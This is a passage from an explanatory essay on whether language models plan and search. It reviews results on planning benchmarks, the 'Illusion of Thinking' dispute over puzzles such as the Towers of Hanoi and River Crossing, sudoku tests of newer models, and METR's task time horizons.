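| Sokoban | 21 | 22 | 15 | 15 | 14 |
| Collecting spanners | 15 | 30 | 45 | 45 | 44 |
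| Delivering packages | 33 | 33 | 27 | 30 | 34 |
| Total | 204 | 234 | 205 | 245 | 231 |

Progress was fast. GPT-3.5 solved nothing, GPT-4.1 solved 20 ordinary tasks but no disguised ones, and GPT-5 solved 205 ordinary tasks and 152 disguised ones. Corrêa and colleagues think GPT-5's improvement probably comes from training on problems that require reasoning. Its lower score on the disguised tasks shows that it still depended heavily on names.

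A disguised task can still be familiar. In its written reasoning, Gemini often identified the domain from its structure alone, for example from rules that describe pushing boxes on a grid. It regularly recognized stacking blocks, painting tiles, Sokoban and delivering packages, but never the other four domains. With the disguise, its score fell by seven tasks in each group, from 104 to 97 in the recognized domains and from 141 to 134 in the others. If recognition explained its success, the score should have fallen less in the recognized domains.

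These results show that language models can produce long, new action sequences. Several of the valid plans had more than 200 steps, and one of GPT-5's elevator plans had 1,729. The results are less informative about search, because simple rules can solve some of the tasks. When stacking blocks, Gemini often just put everything on the table and then built the goal stacks. The spanner domain is an even clearer example, because an agent that needs spanners to tighten nuts at a gate can simply collect every spanner on the way. LAMA, which searches for plans, solved 15 tasks there, while both language models in the table solved all 45.

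The planners remained ahead in Sokoban, where a single wrong push can make the task unsolvable. The language models were also behind on the elevator tasks, which hardly require search, so their failures there probably come from slips in long plans. The planners also ran on a single processor core and usually took only seconds on the tasks they solved, whereas the language models require large clusters of graphics processors.

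### The Illusion of Thinking

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) was more pessimistic, and it started a public dispute in June 2025. It tested *reasoning models*, language models trained to write long chains of thought, on four puzzles of adjustable size: the Towers of Hanoi, block stacking, a puzzle with jumping checkers, and River Crossing. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.

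Reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 did better than ordinary versions of the same models on puzzles of moderate size. On larger puzzles, the accuracy of both fell to almost zero. As puzzles approached this size, the reasoning models also wrote less reasoning, although they were well below their limit of 64,000 tokens. In the Towers of Hanoi, accuracy collapsed at around eight disks, and including a complete algorithm in the prompt hardly changed this.

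Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, raised several objections:

- **Output limits.** A move takes about ten tokens to write, and the number of moves doubles with each disk. The models sometimes stopped early and remarked that the pattern continues.
- **Impossible puzzles.** With a boat for three, River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs, but the study counted these cases as failures.
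- **Length and difficulty.** The Towers of Hanoi has a long solution but a simple rule for each move. Stacking blocks in the fewest moves, which the prompt asked for, is NP-hard.

The second objection is clearly right. The first is only partly right, since eight disks take 255 moves, or roughly 2,550 tokens, and by Lawsen's own estimate 64,000 tokens are enough for about twelve disks. Lawsen also reported that models could write a short program to solve the puzzle for fifteen disks, though from too few trials for a firm result. The program is the same for three disks as for fifteen and appears in many textbooks, so this test doesn't show that a model can carry out the moves.

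Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, removed the output limit by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. The model still began to fail at around eight disks. *Lost in Context* (2026) suggests that the explanation depends on the model. It tested puzzles of up to 12 disks, all well within the output limits, and divided failures into those caused by a lack of capability and those caused by "context anxiety", roughly a tendency to cut a long answer short when there is still room for it. Context anxiety accounted for 73% of failures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 66% for DeepSeek-R1, both in the original study, but only 11% for the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

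Performance can also collapse suddenly without a sudden loss of ability. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of getting each move wrong, independently of the other moves. It then solves five disks 73% of the time, eight disks 8% of the time and ten disks about once in 30,000 attempts. The model's problem would be carrying out the plan rather than finding it, which would explain why the algorithm in the prompt didn't help. Meyerson and colleagues' voting scheme, which got language models through twenty disks, works by removing such errors. But a constant error rate can't be the whole explanation, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes went wrong before move 50 with twelve disks but got past move 100 with ten.

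River Crossing is better evidence about search. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested only solvable cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably got 100 pairs across with a boat for four. The hardest cases had four or five pairs and a boat for three. The researchers attribute the difficulty to how few solutions these cases have. When the boat holds more, many routes work and longer puzzles aren't harder.

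### Search in plain text

The chains of thought that Shojaee and colleagues published look much more like search than anything researchers have found inside a chess network. In the smallest River Crossing puzzle, with two pairs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet repeatedly proposed a first crossing, checked it against the rules and rejected it before settling on a plan. It considered several candidates, evaluated each and revised its choice, with an explicit objective written in the prompt.

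The model was weakest at evaluating moves. It rejected three legal first crossings because it misapplied the rule, and it failed to notice an illegal crossing in its final plan. Search with an unreliable check can be worse than no search. On the easiest puzzles, models often found the right solution early and then explored wrong ones, and the ordinary models did as well or better with fewer tokens. On puzzles of moderate size, where trying alternatives should help most, the right solution tended to appear late, after several wrong ones.

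A model's readable search may not be a complete record of how it decides. *Ceiling of a Task* proves that a model must use the content of its chain of thought to solve some tasks, but the theorems don't require that content to be a faithful or even intelligible account of the model's reasons.

### Newer models

Models released later in 2025 still failed on this kind of puzzle, though not at the same point as earlier models. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), most models broke down between levels 2 and 6 of River Crossing, but Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro remained stable throughout. All the models solved the three easiest levels of a Rubik's Cube task, but only DeepSeek V3.2 solved the sixth.

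*Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026) includes tests on even newer models. In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4-Pro each attempted 200 very hard sudokus and solved none. In October, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol attempted 50:

| Model | No answer | Answer breaks a sudoku rule | Solved, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 14 | 3 | 33 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6 | 4 | 40 |
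| GPT-6.1 Sol | 11 | 12 | 27 |

The last column is what remains after subtracting the first two kinds of failure, and a few other wrong answers reduce it slightly. Claude's 14 missing answers came from reaching the output token limit. The other two models' missing answers came from technical errors, sometimes after as long as 52 minutes.

A sudoku has at most 81 cells to fill in, so its solution is short. But in very hard ones, simple rules settle few cells, and people and programs usually try a number and see whether it leads to a contradiction. The argument for search is strongest for problems like this, and running out of tokens is an unsurprising way to fail at them. The same three models solved almost all the hard puzzles of another type, Snowflake, in under a minute with a few thousand tokens.

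### What task length measures

The best-known measure of progress on long tasks is the *50% time horizon* from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. It is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put GPT-4, released in 2023, at 3.5 minutes and GPT-5 at 214 minutes, though a correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. In May 2026, METR's tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, listed an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current set of tasks.

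A 50% horizon is also a modest standard of reliability. If failures occurred at a constant rate per hour of human work, a model with a 16-hour horizon would have a 90% success rate on tasks of about two and a half hours.

*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,547 papers on language models that carry out long tasks. Chen, Wang and Qu distinguish METR's time horizon from the number of decisions a task requires, which is what "horizon" means here. They accept that METR has measured rapid growth but don't treat that growth as a law, because it is disputed whether tasks remain comparable across generations of models and whether the results carry over to messier real work. They add that the same model can complete longer tasks when the software that runs its tools, stores its notes and retries failed steps is better. A longer time horizon may therefore reflect improvements outside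 the network.

A time horizon also doesn't measure combinatorial novelty or search. Sixteen hours of work could consist of a hundred familiar jobs in a familiar order, or it could require a combination that nobody has tried. A model might complete the work by applying a good rule at every step, by writing down and comparing several plans, or by using both methods in different parts of the task. Chen and colleagues class search as one kind of planning method for such systems, alongside splitting a task into subtasks and predicting the effects of actions.

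To find out whether long, new tasks require search, researchers would have to vary length, novelty and the number of risky choices separately. The River Crossing puzzle partly does this, though it wasn't designed to. With a boat that holds four, adding pairs makes the task longer but it stays easy, while a boat that holds three can make a much shorter task hard.
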